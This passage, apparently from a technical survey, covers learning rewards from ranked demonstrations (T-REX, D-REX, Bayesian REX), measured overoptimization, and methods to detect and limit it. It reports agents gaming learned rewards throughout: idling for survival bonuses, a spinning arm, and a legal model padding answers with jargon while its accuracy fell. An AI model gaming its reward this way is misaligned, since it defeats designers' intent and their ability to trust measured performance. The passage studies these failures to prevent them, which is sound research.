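Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting policy, r the learned return and β the strength of the limit, the best policy gives each trajectory τ the probability

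π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ)/β )

When the limit is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, and the difference between the two sets its relative rate of growth. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The differences are 0.32 for successes and 0.29 for wrong drawers, so the two grow almost equally fast. The remaining failures, which average about 0.18, become rarer. Training can therefore encourage a bad outcome even when the learned reward ranks it below success.

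Luo and colleagues also tested such predictions, made before training, on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block. The policy chose between two cubes by their position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whichever cube it was. When a decoy cube was in that position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the two arrangements where the calculation predicted no increase, the share fell to zero.

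If the limit is weak, the highest scores matter more than the averages, so wrong outcomes with the top scores start to replace successes. In one set of drawer experiments, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour and its success rate fell. T-REX is an extreme case because it sets no such limit.

### How hard can an agent optimize?

Overoptimization occurs when further gains on a learned reward stop improving the true reward or start to reduce it. In the best-known measurements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models on a learned reward and used a second, fixed model in place of human judgement. According to Aouad and colleagues, the true reward first rose with the square root of K, the divergence between the new policy and the starting one, then stalled or fell beyond some value of K.

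Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain that also depends on the number of comparisons M:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 66 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 4.9, so increasing the divergence K beyond 4.9 does not raise the limit. Sampling 360 answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward produces about this much divergence.

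The formula doesn't strictly apply to T-REX, whose features can carry over to new situations. But it suggests that if those features stop being reliable, a dozen ranked games can justify only a little optimization against the learned reward.

True performance can also fall almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model as it trained on a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the true reward.

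| Training step, of 476 | Divergence from start | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The accuracies come from only 84 questions, so each is uncertain by several percentage points. The full training run gives clearer evidence. On 320 other questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The trained model's answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

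As optimization of a learned reward increases, true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The outcome depends on which behaviours the errors in the learned reward favour, not just on the size of those errors.

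The paper illustrates this with a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy gives every answer the wrong score, but the highest-scoring answer is still the right one. In a game, however, the same error can be serious, because if the learned reward adds a constant to every step, an agent that controls the length of the game can keep collecting it, as the D-REX agents did at the start screen.

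## Testing a learned reward and limiting its exploitation

Some faults in a learned reward are visible in the demonstrations used to fit it, but others appear only after an agent has trained on the reward and reached states that no demonstration visited. Checks on the demonstrations are easy and make sense as a first step, but they can't replace examining the trained agent.

### Held-out comparisons and deliberate failures

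The easiest check is to hold back some demonstrations, fit the reward to the rest, and count how often it ranks the held-back ones correctly. Holding back individual pairs is not enough, because the network may have learned both trajectories' ranks from other pairs. With 12 demonstrations, holding back three leaves 36 pairs for fitting and 30 for testing.

Although a low score is a reason to stop, a high score is only weak evidence that the learned reward is reliable, as the spinning Reacher arm showed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still be much too high in some region, and optimization then concentrates there.

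A person can make the test harder by playing badly on purpose. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, one of the researchers recorded four Beam Rider games of equal length: one played well, one played poorly, one in which the player pretended to play while avoiding hits, and one in which the player steered into enemy fire. The average learned returns were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6 respectively, in the same order as the true scores.

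The same test exposed a fault in the reward learned for Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier for 938 steps scored no points but received a learned return of 83.0. Another player, who shot only the aliens in two columns, scored 315 points in 728 steps but received only 56.2. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring games also had the three highest learned returns. The learned reward favored good play, but it gave too much credit for survival. Recording games like these takes minutes, but it only covers failures that someone has thought of.

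### Which inputs drive the reward

A saliency map shows how much the learned reward would change if one input changed slightly. Tien and colleagues ran a trained agent once, passed its states and actions through the reward network, and computed the derivative of the reward with respect to every input at every step. They also plotted how widely each input varied during the run.

The two plots have to be read together because an input's effect on the reward depends on both its derivative and its range. An input with a derivative of 0.01 and a range of 100 can change the reward by 1, while one with a derivative of 0.5 and a range of 1 can change it by only 0.5. For the Reacher arm, the derivative for rotation speed was small and positive, but the speed varied over a very wide range, so it could still change the reward substantially. In Feeding, the derivative for the signed distance to the mouth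 stayed almost constant, whereas under a correct reward it would have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

A map made from the demonstrations alone could miss the Reacher fault, because the arm never spun that fast in them. The method also needs inputs with fixed meanings. An Atari network that takes four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, and a person would have to guess which object each bright patch represents. Even with named inputs, the derivatives describe only the states on the plotted run, so the reward may behave differently in other states.

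### Distances between rewards

EPIC, the measure that Tien and colleagues used to compare learned rewards with true ones, first removes differences in scale and shaping, which don't affect the best policy. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of states and actions:

distance = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. For the larger of the two networks that Tien and colleagues compared, the distance rose from 0.210 on the ranked trajectories to 0.707 during reinforcement learning, so the correlation between the network's learned reward and the true reward fell from 0.91 to zero.

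The fitting data alone can sometimes reveal a missing input. On the ranked trajectories, the Feeding reward's distance was 0.684 without information about the food, compared with 0.165 with it.

A practitioner who doesn't know the true reward can't measure how far a learned reward is from it, but can fit two rewards from different random initializations and compare them. If they agree on the demonstrations but disagree on the states the agent visits, at least one is wrong on those states. Even if they agree on both, they may share an error that comes from the demonstrations.

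Another measure, which needs no reward, is the divergence between the agent's trajectories and those used to fit the reward. Tien and colleagues estimated it from the outputs of a classifier trained to distinguish 50 trajectories of each kind. In Feeding, the divergence was 4.7 with full information and 45.7 without information about the food. But a large divergence doesn't prove exploitation, since T-REX's successful Breakout agent also had to depart far from the demonstrations.

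### Watching the agent

Of these checks, only watching the trained agent directly compares its behaviour with what the person wanted. Watching easily exposes failures like the spinning arm, but it works less well when the agent fails rarely or when the failure resembles competent play. An early version of Bayesian REX produced a Beam Rider agent that darted left and right between two lines of enemy fire. In a short clip, this might have looked like skilful evasion, but the agent averaged 2.2 points in 2,000 steps.

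Someone watching also has to know what good play looks like. This is harder for behaviour beyond anything demonstrated, which is what the method is meant to produce.

### Bayesian REX: many rewards from one ranking

The checks so far examine a single learned reward. Bayesian REX draws a sample of rewards that fit a ranking, so a practitioner can also see how much those rewards disagree about a policy. The method works in four steps.

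1. **Learn the features.** A network compresses each group of four screens into 64 numbers, φ(s). It trains on the T-REX ranking loss together with four tasks that need no human labels: predicting which action led from one state to the next, predicting the next state's features, estimating how many steps separate two states of the same game, and reconstructing the screen.
2. **Freeze the features.** From then on the reward is a weighted sum, r(s) = w·φ(s), and only the 64 weights w can change. The features of each demonstration τ are added up once and stored as Φ(τ), so its return under any weights is w·Φ(τ).
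3. **Sample the weights.** Start from random weights of length 1, change them slightly and rescale them to length 1. If the new weights explain the ranking better, keep them. Otherwise, keep them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Repeat, recording the current weights each time.
4. **Evaluate a policy.** Run the policy 100 times and average its feature totals to get Φ(π). One matrix multiplication then gives its return under every sampled reward. The 5th percentile of those returns is the lower bound.

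The likelihood in the third step is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the correct order for all ranked pairs. Every return is multiplied by a factor β, which represents confidence in the labels and was 1 in the Atari experiments. With 12 demonstrations, computing the returns for new weights takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 samples from 66 comparisons in about five minutes. Classical Bayesian IRL has to train an agent for each candidate reward, which takes more than ten hours per sample on Atari.

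Two design choices may lead the learned reward to favour survival. Estimating the number of steps between states makes the features more likely to encode elapsed time, and some of the Breakout features seem to track it. The sampler also rejects any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return, so it rarely accepts rewards that are negative on an average step. Learning the features uses the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX doesn't need.

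The researchers trained agents on the mean of the sampled rewards and on the most probable one. For comparison, they trained other agents on an ensemble of five T-REX networks and on a network with dropout, which approximates a sample of rewards by randomly switching off weights. The table gives average true scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | Most probable reward | T-REX ensemble | Dropout |
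|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 5,925.0 | 7,243.1 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 253.7 | 52.6 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 281.5 | 111.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,164.8 | 387.5 |

Both Bayesian REX agents beat the best demonstration on every game, and the one trained on the mean reward outscored T-REX on three of the five. The sampling may not be the only reason for these results, because the agents received the raw reward, without the sigmoid that T-REX applies. Performance also depended on the features. When these were learned only from the four unlabelled tasks, agents scored below 200 on Beam Rider and zero on Enduro.

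### When classical Bayesian IRL does better

A comparison of the two methods used 100 random 6-by-6 grids, which are small enough to solve exactly, and measured how much return each learned policy lost relative to the best one. The suboptimal demonstrations were random walks, ranked by true reward.

| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
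| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random walks | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Bayesian IRL is the better choice if the demonstrations are near-optimal and the problem is small enough to solve repeatedly. It needs no ranking, and with two optimal demonstrations it did far better than Bayesian REX with two ranked random walks. With ten or more demonstrations, ranked random walks were as informative as the same number of optimal demonstrations. Bayesian IRL modelled random walks as purposeful behaviour, and more data didn't help.

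### What the bound catches and what it rejects

In Beam Rider, the idle policy looked good by average return but could be identified using the bound. Agents A to D are stages of one learning program, in order of increasing skill.

| Beam Rider policy | True score | Average learned return | 5th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703.4 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
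| D | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The idle game lasts 99,994 steps, so its bound is only −0.016 per step. Some sampled rewards score an idle step as slightly good and others as slightly bad, and these small differences add up over such a long game.

It also magnifies disagreement about long, skilful games, as in Breakout. The table gives the results before and after the researchers added two recordings to the ranking. "Trained agent" refers to the agent that maximized the most probable reward.

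| Breakout policy | True score | Average before | Bound before | Average after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained agent | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the correction, choosing the policy with the best bound would have meant taking D and giving up about 360 points. The bound also rated the idle policy above A and far above the trained agent. The researchers suggest that the trained agent looked risky because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. The ranking did not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower rows, so the uncertainty in the bound was justified, even though the agent's behavior was a real improvement.

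The correction added one game from the trained agent, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them. After new sampling, the bounds ranked all six policies correctly. This took very little human effort, but someone first had to watch both games and decide which was better.

The bound sometimes fails to detect an exploit. In Seaquest, the idle policy had a bound of 842.5, compared with 25.4 for the best agent that played the game. At least 95% of the sampled rewards gave idling a positive return, so the sample contained too little disagreement for the bound to reveal the problem. Ranking one 3,000-step recording of idling below the demonstrations lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2.

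Although the bound is cautious, it correctly ranked the agent trained on the mean reward above all the others in Enduro and Space Invaders.

The T-REX ensemble gave the idle policy a lower bound below those for A to D on all five games. Bayesian REX failed to do this on Breakout and Seaquest before the extra rankings were added, and dropout failed on three games. But the ensemble ranked A to D in exactly the reverse of the correct order on Breakout.

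The 95% confidence level therefore holds only if the features, the sampling and the rankings are all sound, as the researchers acknowledge. If the 64 features don't describe something the person cares about, the sampled rewards can't differ in how much weight they give it.

### Ranking the agent's own behaviour

The two corrected games illustrate a general remedy: train an agent, rank some of its attempts, refit the reward and train again. The new rankings cover behavior that the old ranking didn't. But this makes T-REX less convenient, because a person has to rank new attempts after each round of training.

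More queries are not always enough. In an appendix, Tien and colleagues describe a process of 50 rounds. In each round, they drew ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with all the old ones, and continued training the reward and the agent. Test error stayed very low, but the agents still performed poorly. If a run started with 120 trajectories, the first round would add 1,245 comparisons. Simulated judges made this feasible, but a person would have to sort the new trajectories into the existing order instead.

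Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success by choosing the comparisons and corrections more carefully. Their method, PBRR, starts with a flawed human-written reward and adds a learned correction, g. In each round, it compares the latest agent's attempts with those of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few demonstrations.

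If the flawed reward gives the agent's attempt 50 and the reference attempt 10, but a person prefers the reference, the correction g could lower the first return or raise the second. PBRR penalizes g² on the preferred attempt, which favours lowering the return of the agent's attempt. It also penalizes changes to both attempts when the flawed reward already ranks them correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the flawed reward has other kinds of error.

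Tests of PBRR covered simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and a small tomato-watering game. PBRR matched or beat every alternative by the end of training and beat the reference policy in all four tasks. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Results were worse and less stable with the ordinary preference loss. They were also worse with the common strategy of asking about the pairs on which the model was most uncertain.

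PBRR only needs an initial reward to correct, so a T-REX reward could replace the handwritten one. But nobody has shown that this would fix the failures on Tien and colleagues' tasks, and the preferences in these experiments were simulated. In the insulin task, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so a repaired reward needs new checks if training continues.

Choosing recordings before any agent trains takes less work. IMPEC, which Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested on grid worlds, needs only about log₂ n comparisons to place a new recording in a list of n. They acknowledge that with so few comparisons, errors in the person's answers may do more damage, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording relative to many others.

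### Training for several rewards at once

If a person can't supply new rankings, the agent can train on the whole sample of rewards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposed an objective for this, called BROIL, that combines the average return with the returns under the least favourable rewards:

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst few percent of the sampled rewards. Unlike the 5th-percentile bound, it reflects how bad those cases are. With λ = 1 the agent optimizes only for the average reward, and with λ = 0 only for the worst cases.

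The original method worked only on small problems with known rules. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapted the objective to PPO. In each round, its method, PG-BROIL, scores the agent's latest attempts under every sampled reward, then gives extra weight in the next update to the rewards under which the agent does worst. This takes more computation but no additional attempts or human judgements.

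In one test, a robot had to collect rubbish on a white area without entering the grey area around it. A person ranked three pairs of recordings. Being on white was correlated with the preferred behaviour, so a reward for staying there explained much of the ranking. An agent trained on the single best-fitting reward collected 2.6 pieces per episode, one trained on the mean of the Bayesian REX sample collected 1.6, and one trained with PG-BROIL collected 8.4. Many of the sampled rewards penalized being on white, so the robot couldn't do well under all of them just by staying there.

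In a second test, the demonstrations contained no information about a region that later lay between a robot arm and its target. The agent trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in that region, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL. Both agents spent about the same time at the target. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the best of five other methods scored 1.7.

These tasks had only two or three hand-chosen features, and for the rubbish and Boxing tasks Javed and colleagues reported the value of λ that worked best. Someone without the true reward would have to guess it, and the Breakout figures before the correction show how much can depend on the guess. Using the 5th percentile in place of CVaR, λ = 0.5 gives these values:

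- **Agent D:** 0.5 × 13.9 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 10.1
- **Trained agent:** 0.5 × 98.2 − 0.5 × 370.2 = −136.0
- **Idle policy:** 0.5 × 41.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 21.1

The idle policy would rank first for any λ between about 0.16 and 0.87, and the agent that scored 401 points would rank first only above 0.87. Robust training therefore can't replace the two extra rankings, which corrected the order for every λ.

More caution also lowers average return by design, and extreme caution can reduce even the worst-case performance it is meant to improve. In a navigation task, the agent trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases, because its training became unstable.

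### From a worst-case reward to a distance penalty

Instead of sampling rewards, a method can guard against every reward that resembles the learned one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true and learned rewards have a correlation of r on the states and actions of a reference policy, which could be a clone of the demonstrator. They then train the agent for the worst reward consistent with that assumption. The calculation produces a penalty on distance from the reference policy:

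improvement ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − G²)

G is the gain in average learned reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, and D² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions. Improvement means the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations. The formula guarantees improvement when G > √(1 − r²)·D.

For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice, the learned rewards of the reference policy's choices follow a bell curve, and r is 0.9. If the agent picks at random from the top 10% of those choices, G is 1.75 and D is 3. G exceeds the required 1.31, so the agent is sure to improve. If it picks from the top 1%, G rises to 2.67, but D rises to 9.95 and G would have to exceed 4.34. The agent may still improve, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. With r = 0.4, improvement isn't guaranteed even when the agent picks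 from the top 10%.

Across five tasks, agents trained this way did better in the worst case than those trained with an earlier distance penalty, ORPO. Liu and colleagues had to choose r for each task, using values from 0.3 to 0.9. In a language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference policy. If the designer knows which features matter, the method can consider only rewards built from those features. This makes it less cautious, but the advantage shrinks when the list of features is incomplete.

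The guarantee covers only agents that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Outside them, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee therefore does not cover a T-REX agent that outperforms its demonstrator by reaching new states.

In a small artificial test, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a single global correction for reward error reduced exploitation but also held back good actions. The method that earned the highest true reward instead reduced each action's influence according to how unreliable its reward was.

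### When the penalty itself becomes a target

Tien and colleagues tried to fix the failures in their own experiments with a distance penalty, but it made them worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the ranked trajectories from those of an agent trained on the learned reward. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward minus λ times the classifier's estimate of the divergence. They tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and none helped.

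The classifier stayed frozen while the new agent trained, so the agent could exploit it as well as the learned reward. The classifier's training data contained only the demonstrations and one earlier agent's behaviour. The new agent could avoid the penalty by finding states unlike either that the classifier wrongly labelled as demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues keep updating their classifier as the agent changes. They found that the original version of ORPO updated the classifier too little, so agents still entered regions that the reference policy rarely or never visited. Training the classifier more thoroughly reduced these visits considerably. The failure in Tien and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence against a fixed penalty, but weaker evidence against one that is updated as the agent changes.

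Even when a penalty works, it makes the agent's performance depend on the quality of the reference policy. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, PBRR outperformed agents that optimized the flawed reward under a distance constraint. None of the constraints worked well because the reference policies weren't good enough. Someone with mediocre demonstrations faces the same problem.

### Quantilization

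Quantilization limits optimization without measuring distance. The agent ranks possible behaviours from a trusted source by their learned reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduced the method as the work of its researcher Jessica Taylor.

With ranked demonstrations, the trusted source could be a clone of the demonstrator. Suppose one in 10,000 of the clone's games exploits a loophole in the learned reward, and all of these games get top scores. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring game from a large enough supply will pick one of them. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% will pick one at most 1% of the time. In general, quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction q, makes any kind of behaviour at most 1/q times as common as in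 the source, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most the same factor.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected every apple. The paper also asks where a trusted source would come from. A clone of the demonstrator is a reasonable candidate only if the demonstrator's failures are harmless, because quantilization can make those failures more common too.

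Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) finds that quantilization offers the best guarantee if the demonstrations are good enough and the learned reward overestimates performance. If the reward underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimization has the better guarantee.

This method gives up most of the improvement that T-REX is designed to achieve. The clone of the Breakout demonstrations averaged 13 points. Picking its best games would raise that average, but no choice of q can produce a 200-point game if the clone never plays one.

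## How far the result is still grounded in the demonstrator

Unlike quantilization, T-REX and D-REX let an agent do things that no demonstrator did. How grounded such an agent is depends on where its behaviour came from. Changing one of the five possible sources while keeping the others fixed shows how much that source matters.

| Source | What it decides | How to test its influence |
|---|---|---|
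| Demonstrations | which states the reward network learns from | compare the agent's states with the recorded ones |
| Ranking | which recorded differences raise the reward | change the order, refit and retrain |
| Engineers' additions | what the network can see, and any extra rewards or penalties | remove them one at a time |
| The network's own tendencies | the scores of states unlike any in the data | refit from a different random start |
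| Search by reinforcement learning | which high-scoring behaviour the agent settles on | train on a reward without task information, such as +1 per step |

### Tracing two Seaquest agents

Seaquest suits this exercise because search with only a survival bonus earns almost nothing there.

The T-REX agent beat its best demonstration by 147 points. Its 12 demonstrations came from the start of a PPO run. Brown and colleagues saved a snapshot every five training updates instead of every 50 because PPO learned the game so quickly. They ranked the demonstrations by true score, but the agent also beat the best demonstration when trained on crowd workers' rankings, so fallible human judgement could largely replace the true score for ranking. They also hid the oxygen meter and the diver count so that the network could not reward either directly.

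Brown and colleagues searched for the screens with the highest and lowest learned reward. The highest showed the submarine in a fairly safe area, and the lowest showed an enemy about to hit it. The agent's caution around enemies therefore probably comes from the ranked games. PPO's search determined how the agent earned the extra 147 points, and a person would have to watch it play to find out how.

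The D-REX agent beat its best demonstration by 81 points. Nobody ranked its training data, which consisted mainly of games played by a noisy clone and did not include the original demonstrations. The reward network still learned a large penalty for imminent collisions, presumably because a submarine that moves at random hits more enemies.

The human contribution to this agent is the recorded play and the engineers' judgement that idling is bad, which they expressed by ranking recordings of an idle player last. The agent's scores had a standard deviation of only 4.4 points, compared with 109.8 for the clone, so the agent seems to repeat one routine that PPO found. T-REX can also use a person's opinion about which games were better.

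### The same gait, only faster

One argument that the result is still grounded in the demonstrator is that the reward network learns only from attempts at the task, so a feature gains weight only if it rises or falls with rank. For this reason, Brown and colleagues describe adding noise as a way to select the relevant features.

The most visible evidence that the result is still grounded in the demonstrator comes from HalfCheetah, where an agent trained on crawling demonstrations also crawled, but faster. An agent trained on somewhat better demonstrations adopted the gait of the best one and made it a little more stable. The robot, the training algorithm and the penalty on joint forces were the same each time, so the demonstrations must have influenced the gait.

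The demonstrations may have influenced the policy's crawling gait only indirectly. The policy never sees them, and the demonstrator was itself a PPO agent that learned to crawl before it tried to walk upright. A new PPO agent might go through the same crawling stage under almost any reward for moving forward, and stay there if the learned reward doesn't favour anything better. Testing with demonstrations of a gait that PPO doesn't normally discover would distinguish a style inherited from the demonstrator from one that PPO tends to produce anyway.

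### After training starts

The argument against grounding is that nothing ties the policy to the demonstrations once reinforcement learning begins. If two behaviours earn the same learned reward, reinforcement learning does not favour the one that resembles the demonstrator's. In Q*bert, the T-REX agent learned to lure Coily off the pyramid, which no demonstration had shown, and the procedure could not check whether the demonstrator would approve.

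Such a tie to the demonstrator can limit performance. The earlier Atari system that made about 3,400 queries during training also pushed the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions above that of the alternatives. It beat its best demonstration on only three of nine games. A related method that trained on the true reward as well as demonstrations did so on 14 of 41. These figures overstate this effect, because many of the demonstrations were excellent and left little room for improvement.

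The spinning Reacher arm contradicts the argument from training data, because its reward network also learned only from attempts at the task. But HalfCheetah and Seaquest show that the result isn't arbitrary. The ranked demonstrations influence how the agent's behavior departs from them, but don't limit how far it departs.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Staying close to the demonstrator is only desirable where the demonstrator did what they meant to do. Behaviour alone can't show where that is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every state knows the policy π, and therefore that

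p(R) = π

but this doesn't determine R. Suppose a commuter always walks to work through a park, although a shorter route exists. At least four explanations fit:

- The commuter enjoys the park and plans well.
- The commuter wants to arrive quickly but wrongly believes the park is the shortest way.
- The commuter wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The commuter hates the park and always chooses the worst option.

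Every reward function is consistent with π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer can already predict everything the commuter will do. Whatever policy the observer adopts for the commuter, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, which they define as the one that the shortest computer program can describe, also fails. Any program for a realistic explanation can compute π by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines then turn π into a fixed routine with no goals, or into a reward for doing exactly what π does. These empty explanations are therefore nearly as short as the shortest one possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the example of the commuter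 who hates the park, adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number is known to affect what people will pay for goods, and a full description would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal. The result also assumes a programming language in which the conversions are short.

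The observer therefore needs beliefs that don't come from the observations, about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. This assumption fails when someone repeats the same mistake, because the mistake then looks like a preference.

A ranking can supply the missing evidence. If the commuter watches recordings of both walks and ranks the shorter one higher, the first explanation no longer fits. But ranking is also behaviour, and someone who preferred the longer walk but reversed every judgement would give the same ranking. T-REX rules this out by assuming that the higher-ranked attempt is probably better, so it relies on an assumption about how well people compare attempts instead of one about how well they act.

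Trusting a ranking is usually easier to defend than trusting the demonstrator's play, since a poor player can often still tell which of two games went better. But rankings can be wrong too, and crowd workers ranked only 59% of Enduro pairs correctly. Even correct rankings don't guarantee a correct reward. Kim and colleagues prove that on some datasets a T-REX-style method stays wrong by at least a fixed amount, however closely a mixture of the demonstrators matches the best policy. Their remedy is to declare a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short, which is another normative assumption.

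### What noise can reveal

D-REX produces its ranking from the demonstrations, a simulator and random numbers. The commuter who enjoys the park and the one who is mistaken about the distance take the same route, so D-REX would build the same clone for both commuters, generate the same noisy walks with the same labels, and learn the same reward. That reward would probably favour the park, because random steps lead away from it.

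D-REX adds the normative assumption that noise makes behaviour worse. This rules out a commuter who wants nothing, since noise would make no difference, and one who always chooses the worst option, since noise would help. But it can't distinguish a choice the commuter enjoys from one made in error.

Brown and colleagues' calculation of error rates hides this problem, because it assumes that the clone is equally likely to err in every state. Suppose instead that a clone with four possible actions always acts correctly in 900 of 1,000 steps and always wrongly in the other 100. These are the expected errors, if the states don't depend on earlier actions:

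| Steps | No noise | Only random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 where the clone is right | 0 | 675 |
| 100 where the clone is wrong | 100 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 750 |

The label is correct for the attempt as a whole, but in the 100 problem steps it ranks the attempt with more mistakes higher, which encourages the network to reward the demonstrator's systematic error.

Adding noise to the actions shows which results depend on skill. On HalfCheetah, the clone did far worse than the demonstration and the D-REX agent did far better. The agent became much better at something that random actions disrupt, which here was what the demonstrator wanted.

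Brown and colleagues also suggest that noisy runs of a clone can stand in for demonstrations in environments with different rules. These runs are a weak substitute because the clone doesn't adapt to the new rules. A person does, and how they adapt reveals something about their goals. If the park were closed, the commuter who enjoys it might look for another park, while the mistaken one would not.

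### What the human controls, and when

These differences make it possible to compare three ways of training an agent by what they leave in human hands.

| | Cloning | Reward fixed before training | Reward updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | actions to copy | attempts and, in T-REX, their order | comparisons of the agent's new behaviour |
| When it counts | before training | before training | throughout training |
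| What it controls | the action in each familiar state | which differences count as improvements | which new behaviours the agent keeps |
| Response to an unwanted behaviour | add corrected actions and retrain | change the data, refit and retrain | rank it low and continue |
| Comparisons in the Atari examples | none | at most 66 for T-REX, none for D-REX | about 3,400 |

With a fixed reward, the human finishes judging before the agent produces the behaviour that most needs judging. Continuing feedback lets the human judge that behaviour, but it grounds the agent in what the human approves of rather than what the human did. For example, Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned to do a backflip without a demonstration. Continuing feedback also works only if the human notices the fault and the new comparisons correct it. In Tien and colleagues' study, new comparisons failed to do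 so over 50 rounds of retraining.

### Ranking a person's writing above the model's

Developers of language models use the same idea when they have examples of good answers but no comparisons. The model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the developers rank the examples above them. Many of these methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward network. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is instead

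r(x, y) = α · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model and α sets the scale. An answer earns a high reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the reference.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which repeats this process in rounds. Each round trains the model to prefer the examples to the answers it generated after the previous round. With 50,000 examples, this raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. But training is complete only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the examples, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform. The examples in the experiment came from dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the model was grounded in the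 writing of other models.

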